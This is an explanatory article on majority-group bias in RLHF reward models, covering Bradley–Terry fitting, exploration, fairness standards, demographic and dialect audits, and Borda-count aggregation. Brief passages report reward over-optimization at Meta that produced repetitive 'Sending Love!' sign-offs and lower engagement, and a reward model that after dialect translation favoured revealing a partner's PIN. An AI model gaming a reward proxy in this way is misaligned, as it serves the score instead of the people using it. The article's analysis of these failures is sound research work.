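# Majority-group bias in reward models and exploration in preference learning

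## How AI systems learn from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. They then train the system to produce responses that score well. If most of the choices come from one group of people, the finished system can work well for that group and poorly for others. This majority-group bias can sustain itself, because when a system rarely produces a certain kind of response, people rarely judge it, and developers get little evidence that some people would have liked it. The usual remedy for such gaps in evidence is exploration, which means choosing what to show or whom to ask partly in order to learn.

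Developers rely on people's choices because many qualities of a response are hard to specify but easy to recognise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. No rule determines which is better, and few people could write down what they want from such a poem, but nearly anyone can choose between the two.

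### One prompt, from choice to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real prompt from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the responses of many language models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person chose GPT-4's response. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It does not show whether the person cared about the right name or liked the note of caution.

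In ordinary RLHF, both responses come from the system being trained. That system is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and developers sample from it twice. They have usually already fine-tuned it to imitate good answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. The version at the start of RLHF is called the reference policy.

Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in a small "head" that outputs one number. The body of the network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the head computes a weighted sum. To connect these scores to choices, nearly everybody uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people choose response A over response B with probability

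P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 for A gives 0.73, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, if people choose A with probability 0.8, the reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Fitting the model means finding scores under which the recorded choices were likely. For each comparison the loss is

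loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the weights to raise that answer's score relative to the other's. Developers minimise the average loss over all comparisons, which amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. If the features stay fixed and training changes only the head, this is logistic regression on the differences between the answers' features.

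The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so only differences can be learned. Adding 100 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove a slightly stronger statement in *Direct Preference Optimization*: adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that is best under the training objective. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that wins its comparison may still be bad if the other response was worse. A large difference shows that people choose predictably, which doesn't mean that they care a great deal. Some researchers add a multiplier for how consistently each annotator chooses, but the standard formula has none.

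The last step trains the policy π against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of their probability under π divided by their probability under π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy near its starting point and a small one gives the reward more say. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation approach the maximum in small steps, making high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

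The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those that people have compared. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which training optimized too strongly for the reward model's score. The twelfth version of the chat model behind the company's AI characters beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high figure, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

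For a given reward model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant for the prompt that cancels when two responses are compared. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can train the policy directly on the recorded choices without an explicit reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and learns from the same choices, so it does not correct for an unbalanced dataset.

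### Who does the choosing

The reward r in these formulas depends only on the prompt and the response. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model therefore assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. When people differ, the result depends on whose choices are in the data, and those choices come from two rather different populations.

Annotators are people whom a developer or contractor pays to compare responses, generally under written guidelines. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and lists as open questions who these people are, how many would be enough to represent a population, and whether they follow their instructions or their own values. Published figures are scarce, but *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI platform, states that its developers employed between 40 and 250 annotators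 at different stages. Most were Arabic speakers from various places, and at peak they contributed up to 10,000 prompts a day, an average of at least forty each. A pool of this size can be heavily skewed simply by where the contractor recruits, which languages the work requires, or which few people work the most hours. Fanar's developers chose Arabic deliberately, but that choice does not determine the balance among Arabic speakers.

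Developers also log reactions from users of the finished product, a much larger pool than hired raters but a self-selected one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people leave in Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often use them to say goodbye. The researchers counted every response without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or never taps hearts. A group that rarely reacts would therefore look dissatisfied in such data.

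A policy trained with a substantial weight on this reward received 28% more love reactions in a live test, and its tone became noticeably more bubbly for everyone. Over-optimizing this reward produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The number of love reactions doesn't show whether people who never give them welcomed the new tone.

Many products learn from both users and annotators. In Meta's character system, the conversations come largely from users, while the main reward comes from annotators who rank possible replies. Predictions of user behaviour, such as whether somebody continues the conversation, are secondary because Nie and colleagues found those signals noisy. To keep the data from being lopsided, the team limits each character to 3% of the conversations and adjusts the mix of regions and languages to match either the original traffic or a chosen target. Matching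 the original traffic leaves small groups with the same small share. Both measures balance the conversations rather than the people who judge them.

### Fixed datasets and live loops

In offline learning, developers collect comparisons once and train on that fixed dataset, as in the original version of DPO. The new policy has no influence on the data, so if a certain kind of response was never compared, further training can't reveal who likes it.

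In online learning, the current policy generates the responses that people compare next. Meta's character system is a large example, with 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After each deployment, its developers logged and filtered conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies, refitted the reward models, trained a new policy and tested it on a random sample of users before the next deployment. Other developers run slower loops of the same kind. According to Lambert, they do this because each model has its own style, and comparisons are most useful when the responses are close to those the current policy produces.

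The term "online" can be misleading because the policy always generates new responses during reinforcement learning, but a fixed reward model, rather than a person, scores them. The system learns more about people's preferences only when it receives new human choices. The policy then influences which responses people compare. This can fill gaps in the data, but it can also create new ones, because responses that the policy has almost stopped generating no longer come up for comparison.

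### Exploration and regret

The simplest case of the problem is a recommender with two items that shows each visitor one item and records whether they like it. 60% of visitors like item 1 and 70% like item 2, but the recommender has to estimate these rates from their responses. Among the first twelve visitors, seven of the ten who saw item 1 liked it, as did one of the two who saw item 2, so the estimates are 70% for item 1 and 50% for item 2.

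Greedy learning acts on the current best estimate without deliberate exploration, so the recommender shows item 1. More data pull its estimate down towards the true 0.6, which is still above 0.5. Item 2 very likely never appears again, so its estimate stays based on two people's opinions. The recommender now has a very accurate estimate for item 1 but makes the wrong choice every time.

Regret is the total reward lost over time by not giving the best response from the start. The greedy recommender loses 0.1 likes per visitor on average, so after 10,000 visitors its regret is about 1,000 likes. If it instead shows each item to 500 people and then keeps the winner, it loses about 50 likes on the 500 who see item 1, a twentieth of the greedy recommender's regret, and the chance of settling on the wrong item is below one in a thousand. Cleverer rules lose less while exploring. A common one adds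 a bonus to each estimate that grows with its uncertainty, so after only two showings of item 2, it would immediately show that item again.

Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, or a contextual bandit if the best choice depends on some circumstance. RLHF is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the circumstance and the response is the choice. Unlike the recommender, a policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might give, so it does not get stuck as completely. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this property to show that, with the penalty, the regret of greedy learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The recommender's regret, by comparison, grows by the same amount with every visitor. The paper also has an offline result on how many comparisons are needed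 to learn a good policy, which holds only if the fixed dataset covers the responses that the best policy would give.

The recommender could treat its visitors as interchangeable. When visitors differ, a system has to explore whom to ask as well as what to show.

### Two groups and two responses

In this example, 80% of people belong to the majority, group M, and 20% to the minority, group N, so the minority's share is s = 0.2. "Majority" and "minority" refer only to group size. Each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its size. Everyone compares the same two responses to the same prompt, such as a request for advice on sleeping better. Response A is one plain sentence, and response B is a long plan with headings and lists.

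| Group | Share of people and comparisons | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (majority) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| N (minority) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two groups want different things, but neither response is incorrect and nobody is making a mistake. Members of N agree with one another somewhat more than members of M do. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the group of the person who chose. A pooled reward model, which is fitted to everyone's choices regardless of who made them, can assign only one value of r(A) − r(B) for both groups.

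## What counts as majority-group bias, and how large it is

A system has majority-group bias if it serves a group worse because that group supplied fewer of the choices the system learned from. A gap between two groups is not enough to establish this bias, since the gap could have another cause. A direct test would change one group's share of the comparisons and retrain, keeping everyone's preferences and the underlying language model the same. In the sleep-advice example, people choose A in 66% of all comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). If group N supplied 60% of the comparisons instead of 20%, that figure would drop to 38%, and B would become the more popular response even though no one's preferences had changed. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on a controlled sentiment task, with minority shares from 1% to 20%. Most studies of real populations can only compare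 groups at the shares already in the data.

### Four problems under one name

The phrase covers four problems, and a system can have one without the others.

A reward model may predict the minority's choices less accurately. Since most choices in the example favour A, a pooled reward model gives A the higher score. Somebody who guessed people's choices from that score would get 80% of group M's choices right and 10% of group N's. Even somebody who knew everybody's group would get only 80% right for M and 90% for N, so pooling lowers accuracy for N by 80 percentage points and doesn't change it for M.

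An aggregation rule may favour the majority even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. A developer who knows that 66% of choices favour A may still decide to give everybody A. When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer can record the percentages or only the winner. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that recording only the winner discards information. A 66–34 split then looks the same in the training data as a unanimous vote.

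A policy may become more one-sided than the people it learned from. If people choose A 66% of the time and the policy produces it 95% of the time, training has exaggerated the majority's lead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports, using a survey in five countries, that people's preferences vary far more than the default answers of a range of language models. This is evidence that the models are one-sided, but it doesn't show which stage of training made them so.

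A learner may also stop gathering evidence about the minority, as would happen to N once the policy had almost stopped producing B. This develops over several rounds of training, so audits of published reward models, which test a fixed model once, cannot detect it.

### Hard cases for the definition

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer one and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% of people every time, while one that samples the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. The average share of people pleased is nearly the same, at 51% for the first system and 50.02% for the second (0.51² + 0.49²).

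Always giving the popular answer fits the causal definition, since a shift of two points in the groups' shares would hand everything to the other side. Yet the reward model may have estimated the 51% exactly, and no other single policy has a better average. The trouble comes from giving everyone the same answer. Barreto and colleagues make the point with a game in which a player picks a response and only then learns which user will judge it. If q is the probability that a user drawn at random prefers A, the best strategy is to pick the more popular response every time, which succeeds with probability

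max(q, 1 − q).

If the player sees the user h first and knows that user's own probability q_h, the success rate becomes

the average over users of max(q_h, 1 − q_h),

which is never lower. In the 51/49 case it rises from 51% to 100%. In the sleep-advice example, knowing each user's group is enough to raise it from 66% to 82%.

Noise in the minority's choices can produce an accuracy gap without any majority-group bias. If the members of N tossed a coin for every comparison, a reward model would predict half of their choices correctly whatever their share, and no policy would please them more than another. The accuracy gap between M and N would be 30 points. To tell noise from preference, researchers have to ask the same people twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt twice and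 gave scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The search kept only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

Noise also averages out only if it is independent across raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not measured, that the effects of conditions which push many raters in the same direction, such as prolonged stress at work, would survive averaging and end up in the reward model. This would be a particular problem for small groups, because if a single contractor employs all the annotators from one group, nobody can separate the group's tastes from the effects of the contractor's working conditions.

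Some minorities have preferences that a developer should not satisfy. If 5% of users want a chatbot to insult a particular ethnic group, a developer who refuses is not showing majority-group bias, provided the developer would also refuse if these users made up 60%. The decision should depend on what users want rather than how many want it, because majorities can want harmful things too. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) raises the same difficulty about which feedback is legitimate. People's preferences may conflict with other people's interests or with their own, as when somebody wants a human-like chatbot despite evidence that such chatbots do harm.

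Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which determine how much their own views should count. In the first, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them freely and the pool need not be representative. In the second, they provide evidence, for example about whether a response is harmful. A small group may be right about this when everyone else is wrong, because its members are the ones who suffer the harm, so a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions. In the third, they have authority as a representative sample of the public, rather like a small legislature, so proportions matter a great deal. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and deciding on the annotators' role for each.

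Finally, a small group can do well. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares content-moderation models with annotators from several regions. Using model profiles built on three other datasets, it finds the closest agreement with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and the weakest with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, a far more populous region. A group's population evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a model matches it. Small groups can also benefit from agreeing with the majority. If N chose A 90% of the time, a policy that always gave A would suit N better than M. But N would have no influence on that policy and would lose out as soon as M's tastes changed.

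### Four standards of fair treatment

People who agree about the size of a gap can still disagree about whether it is unfair. In the sleep-advice example, let p be the probability that the policy gives A. A member of M then gets the response that they would have chosen with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, and a member of N with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. Four common standards lead to four different policies:

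| Standard | Policy | Group M | Group N | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | Always A | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| Representation in proportion to numbers | A 80% of the time | 68% | 26% | 60% |
| Priority for the worst-off | A 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pareto improvement on "always A" | A for M, B for N | 80% | 90% | 82% |

The utilitarian case for the highest average is also the best argument that a majority should count for more. Each person counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Out of 1,000 users, always giving A pleases 660 and always giving B pleases 340. Choosing B would treat the satisfaction of one member of N as worth that of several members of M. Someone who did not know their own group, but had an 80% chance of belonging to M, would want the system to give A.

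But the argument is about welfare, which also depends on how much people care, and their choices do not show that. In a switch from A to B, each member of M loses 60 points and each member of N gains 80, and M is four times as large. B would be better on average if the matter were more than three times as important to members of N as to members of M. That is unlikely for sleep advice but quite possible for other topics, such as a religion that only N practises.

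Supporters of proportional representation can point out that a vote gives everybody an equal say but may still leave a fifth of the people with nothing. Coyne notes that majority rule is easiest to defend when people vote on many issues and can expect to be in the majority on some of them. A group that consistently prefers a different style of answer can't expect that. Proportional sampling guarantees that the group's preferred style gets a share of the responses. A representative pool of annotators isn't enough to guarantee this, since the pool in the example already matches the population and always giving A is still the most popular policy. The drawback of proportional sampling is that a policy that can't tell users apart gives 80% of its B responses to members of M, most of whom would have preferred A.

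The idea of giving priority to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference learning by judging a model on the user whom it predicts worst. This standard is appealing because benefits to some people do not make up for losses to others. A high average does not help a user who gets the wrong response nine times out of ten. But following the standard can please far fewer users overall. Per 1,000 users, moving from "always A" to an even split pleases 80 more members of N and 240 fewer members of M. The standard also ignores group size, so the even split would still be best by this standard if N made up one user in a thousand.

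A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and none worse off, so nobody has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. It is the hardest of the four to object to and often the least helpful. With two responses and a single policy for everyone, any change in p helps one group and hurts the other, so no change is a Pareto improvement and the existing policy stays, however lopsided. A Pareto improvement would require something new, such as a third response that both groups like or a system that responds differently to different users.

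### An experiment on who does the choosing

The PRISM dataset comes closest to a test of the causal definition on real people. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models are long out of date, but the dataset is unusual because it links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. It includes about 300 people from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States in samples matched to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. The participants as a whole are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

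In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew small panels from these samples and took the model with the highest average rating in each panel as its choice for everybody. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. They then checked how well each panel's choice suited the people outside it.

Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative panels of 100 when judged by the average for the whole population, but their choices left non-white Americans worse off. Both kinds of panel had the same size, candidate models and selection method, so the difference comes from who was on the panel. This is evidence that under-representation does harm and that an average can hide it. The evidence is limited because the white panels excluded non-white people completely rather than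 including only a few, and because the panels chose among finished models, whereas RLHF trains a new one.

The data also show that the problem in the 51/49 case is common. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's top choice only 45% of the time, although they compared it with at most three others, so any single model would have left most people preferring a different one.

### Reward models and demographic groups

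Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to audit nine published reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They turned each person's ratings into pairs of responses and counted how often the reward model ranked a pair the way the person had. For each attribute, such as age or religion, they subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The table gives the range of that difference across the nine models, in percentage points.

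| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Most of these gaps are modest, and those for religion are probably inflated. The gap between the best and worst groups tends to be larger when there are many groups than when there are three, and small groups are more likely to produce extreme values by chance. One model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not statistically significant, while another's 5.1-point gap for location was highly significant.

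Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because preference data come disproportionately from regions where labour is cheap and English is good. That may be right, but the developers of these models have not published who their annotators were. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B were trained from the same base model on different preference data, and their gaps for religion are 14.9 and 9.9 points. So the preference data probably make a difference, but the two datasets may differ in topics and guidelines as well as in annotators.

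A group can also look badly served partly because few of its members rated the test items. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines language models that predict how different groups would rate a text. When five annotators from a group rate an item, their ratings spread over several points of the scale, but when only one does, a prediction either matches that rating or misses it. When the researchers kept a single random rating per group and item, the gaps between groups shrank substantially for base models, and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, the gaps between racial groups also shrank but remained in every model.

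In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Agreement was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. If the models' annotators were as highly educated as crowdworkers tend to be, the best-matched group did not make most of the choices used to train them. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and opinion surveys differ from the ordinary requests on which people compare chatbot responses.

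### More data from a person does not guarantee better predictions

Gowaikar and colleagues looked at whether a reward model best predicts the users who supplied the most training data. They studied PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 choices between AI-generated images. They found no clear relation between how many training examples a user had supplied and how accurately PickScore predicted that user's choices, which suggests that the amount of data is not decisive.

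Accuracy varied widely among users with more than 20 test comparisons. It averaged 65%, with a 92-point gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted users. Chance explains some of this variation, since an accuracy estimated from 21 comparisons has a standard error of about 10 points. But the standard deviation across users was about 18 points, more than chance alone would produce.

Gowaikar and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. The model's error for the worst-predicted fifth of these people was still nearly five times its error for the best-predicted fifth. The researchers conclude that differences in how people rate explain this gap better than an imbalance in the data. That holds for the amount of data per person, but majority-group bias depends on how many people share a taste, which the experiment did not vary. A model that gives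 each joke a single score can only fit a compromise between raters, and that compromise will be far from the ratings of people whose sense of humour few others share, even if they rate every joke.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, and translated the prompts and responses into the dialect with rule-based software. On average, the reward models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often after translation. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when somebody asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. When the researchers removed the "is"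 from the question and translated the responses, it favoured the reply that gave the PIN.

All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated responses, but this result did not hold for language that people had written. On 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets and their equivalents in mainstream English, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is ideal, because the first used translations and the second used texts that had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot responses. A low score for a response in African American Language also doesn't prove that its speakers are disadvantaged. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which such speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more worrying,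 although that finding depends on the assumption that people would judge the translated responses as they judged the originals.

Mire and colleagues found that African American Language is rare in preference datasets, which they call a "plausible, if partial" explanation for the bias. This doesn't necessarily mean that speakers of the dialect are rare among annotators, since they may well have judged responses in mainstream English.

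*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on the same reasoning problems in standard English and in African American English, each time with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the direction depended on the task. On average, the scores favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. All the effects were small. The average preference also reversed between reward models built on the base version of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and those built on the instruction-tuned version.

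The same study found that nine base language models, before any training on people's choices, all predicted text in the dialect less well than the standard version. On average, they gave each correct next piece of text a probability about 43% lower. A reward model built on such a language model therefore starts out worse at handling the dialect, regardless of who compared the responses.

### Pretraining as a rival cause

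Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide the clearest evidence that the same preference data can produce different reward models. They used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's LLaMA, by the same developer and with the same preference data, ranked "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on LLaMA gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was hard to train away. It was already present in the word probabilities of the original language models.

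If one demographic group cares more about achievement and another about relationships, the choice of base model can favour either group, even when each supplies exactly half of the comparisons. This follows from Christian and colleagues' results, although they did not compare demographic groups.

Two other measurements leave the same question open. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt, kept the response identical, and found that a widely used reward model systematically scored the response higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the scores of image reward models depend on the race and gender of the people pictured, in a pattern that resembles real-world demographics. Both papers measure how a model's scores depend on the people mentioned or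 pictured, which may differ from how well the model predicts what those people would choose. Either pattern could come from the text and images used in pretraining, from the annotators' choices, or from both.

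## What one reward model learns from a mixed population

A reward model trained on pooled preferences can be biased towards the majority even if the underlying language model was not, because of how the Bradley–Terry loss combines conflicting choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a social-choice assumption. Anyone who fits one score to many people's comparisons adopts a particular rule for combining their preferences, intentionally or not. DPO applies the same rule.

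### One pair of responses

Let q be the probability that an annotator drawn at random chooses A over B, and let Δ = r(A) − r(B). With unlimited comparisons of this pair, the average loss is

L(Δ) = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ).

Its slope is σ(Δ) − q. The slope is negative while the predicted probability σ(Δ) is below q and positive once it is above q, so the loss is smallest where the two are equal:

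Δ = log(q / (1 − q)).

The learned reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the pooled choice probability. Its sign always follows the majority of choices, as *Differential Voting* (2026) notes.

In the sleep-advice example, q is 0.66, and the learned difference happens to be +0.66 as well. A reward model fitted to group M alone would learn +1.39, and one fitted to group N alone would learn −2.20. The pooled model roughly halves M's preference and reverses N's. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the estimate of +0.66 more precise.

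If the minority share is s, the pooled probability is 0.8 − 0.7s. It falls to one half at s = 0.3/0.7, so the sign flips only when N supplies more than about 43% of the comparisons. This threshold is below half because members of N agree with one another more than members of M do.

| N's share | Pooled probability of A | Learned difference | Average of the groups' own differences |
|---|---|---|---|
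| 10% | 0.73 | +0.99 | +1.03 |
| 20% | 0.66 | +0.66 | +0.67 |
| 40% | 0.52 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.41 |

The last column weights +1.39 and −2.20 by group size. If these numbers measure how much each group gains from A, the column gives the average gain in welfare. At a share of 20%, the pooled model's estimate of this average is almost exactly right, so improving it would not help N. At 40%, the pooled model favours A although B is slightly better on average.

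### Strength of preference

The error grows when a small group has strong preferences. Suppose that A is worth 0.6 more than B to each member of M and 3 less than B to each member of N. Average welfare is higher with B, because the average value of A minus that of B is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.12. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of M choose A with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.646, and members of N with probability σ(−3) ≈ 0.047. The pooled probability is 0.526, so the reward model scores A about 0.10 above B.

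The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. If N's loss rose from 3 to 30, its members would almost never choose A, instead of one time in twenty-one, but the pooled probability would drop only from 0.526 to 0.517. It would stay above one half however large N's loss became.

A better fitting procedure cannot fix this. A pooled probability of 0.526 could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A by the same slight margin of 0.10. A is better on average in that population, while B is better on average in the population with M and N. If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, nobody could tell the two populations' datasets apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for people who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment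 with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Pooling different people's answers loses information about how strongly each person prefers one option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many answers from one person to the same question would reveal the size of that person's reward difference. This could take a great many answers, since someone with a difference of 10 chooses the lower-reward option about once in 22,000 times. The method also assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more.

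Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers which responses they find helpful, and most customers, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of advice they need to work out how to pay for college. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* when they warn that a weak majority preference can override severe harm to a minority. One of them, Natasha Jaques, uses a similar story about financial aid in GeekWire's *University of Washington researchers craft method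 of fine tuning AI chatbots*.

Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, and that this could be quite dangerous.

### Many responses and the Borda count

Most prompts have many more than two possible responses, and a reward model must fit all the pairs with one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank the responses by their Borda count, a measure from an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward function that can give any response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure a single best solution.

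The reason is visible in the condition for the smallest loss. Leaving aside the small penalty, every response a must satisfy

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a chosen over b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and share features across prompts, so they follow the Borda ranking only approximately.

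If people always choose what they like better, the Borda count is also the response's average percentile in each person's own ranking. A person's favourite response then counts the same whether they would barely miss it or badly need it. The ranking still matches average welfare when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary random noise. A group that cares intensely about one kind of response breaks this condition.

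Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries. A third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Their rewards are:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But people choose a medium summary over either alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium summaries first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Someone who prioritizes the worst-off users could defend this ranking, since a medium summary gives every user a reward of 1, while a short or long one gives two thirds of them 0.

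The ranking also depends on which responses happen to be in the dataset, which is harder to defend. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user compare three responses. One type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but reverses that order when the third makes up 4%. The users and their shares are the same in both cases, and the reversal persists with unlimited data.

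To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer came up for comparison could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four answers came up equally often, the Borda count put the third answer first, although Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party each ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". These figures describe survey answers under an assumed model of choice, so the rate for chatbot responses could be quite different.

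Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real human choices between chatbot responses. In the HH-RLHF dataset, about half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. The researchers measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons, and 25.1% for one trained on both. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the same problem arose because the reward model's input didn't show which standard an annotator had used.

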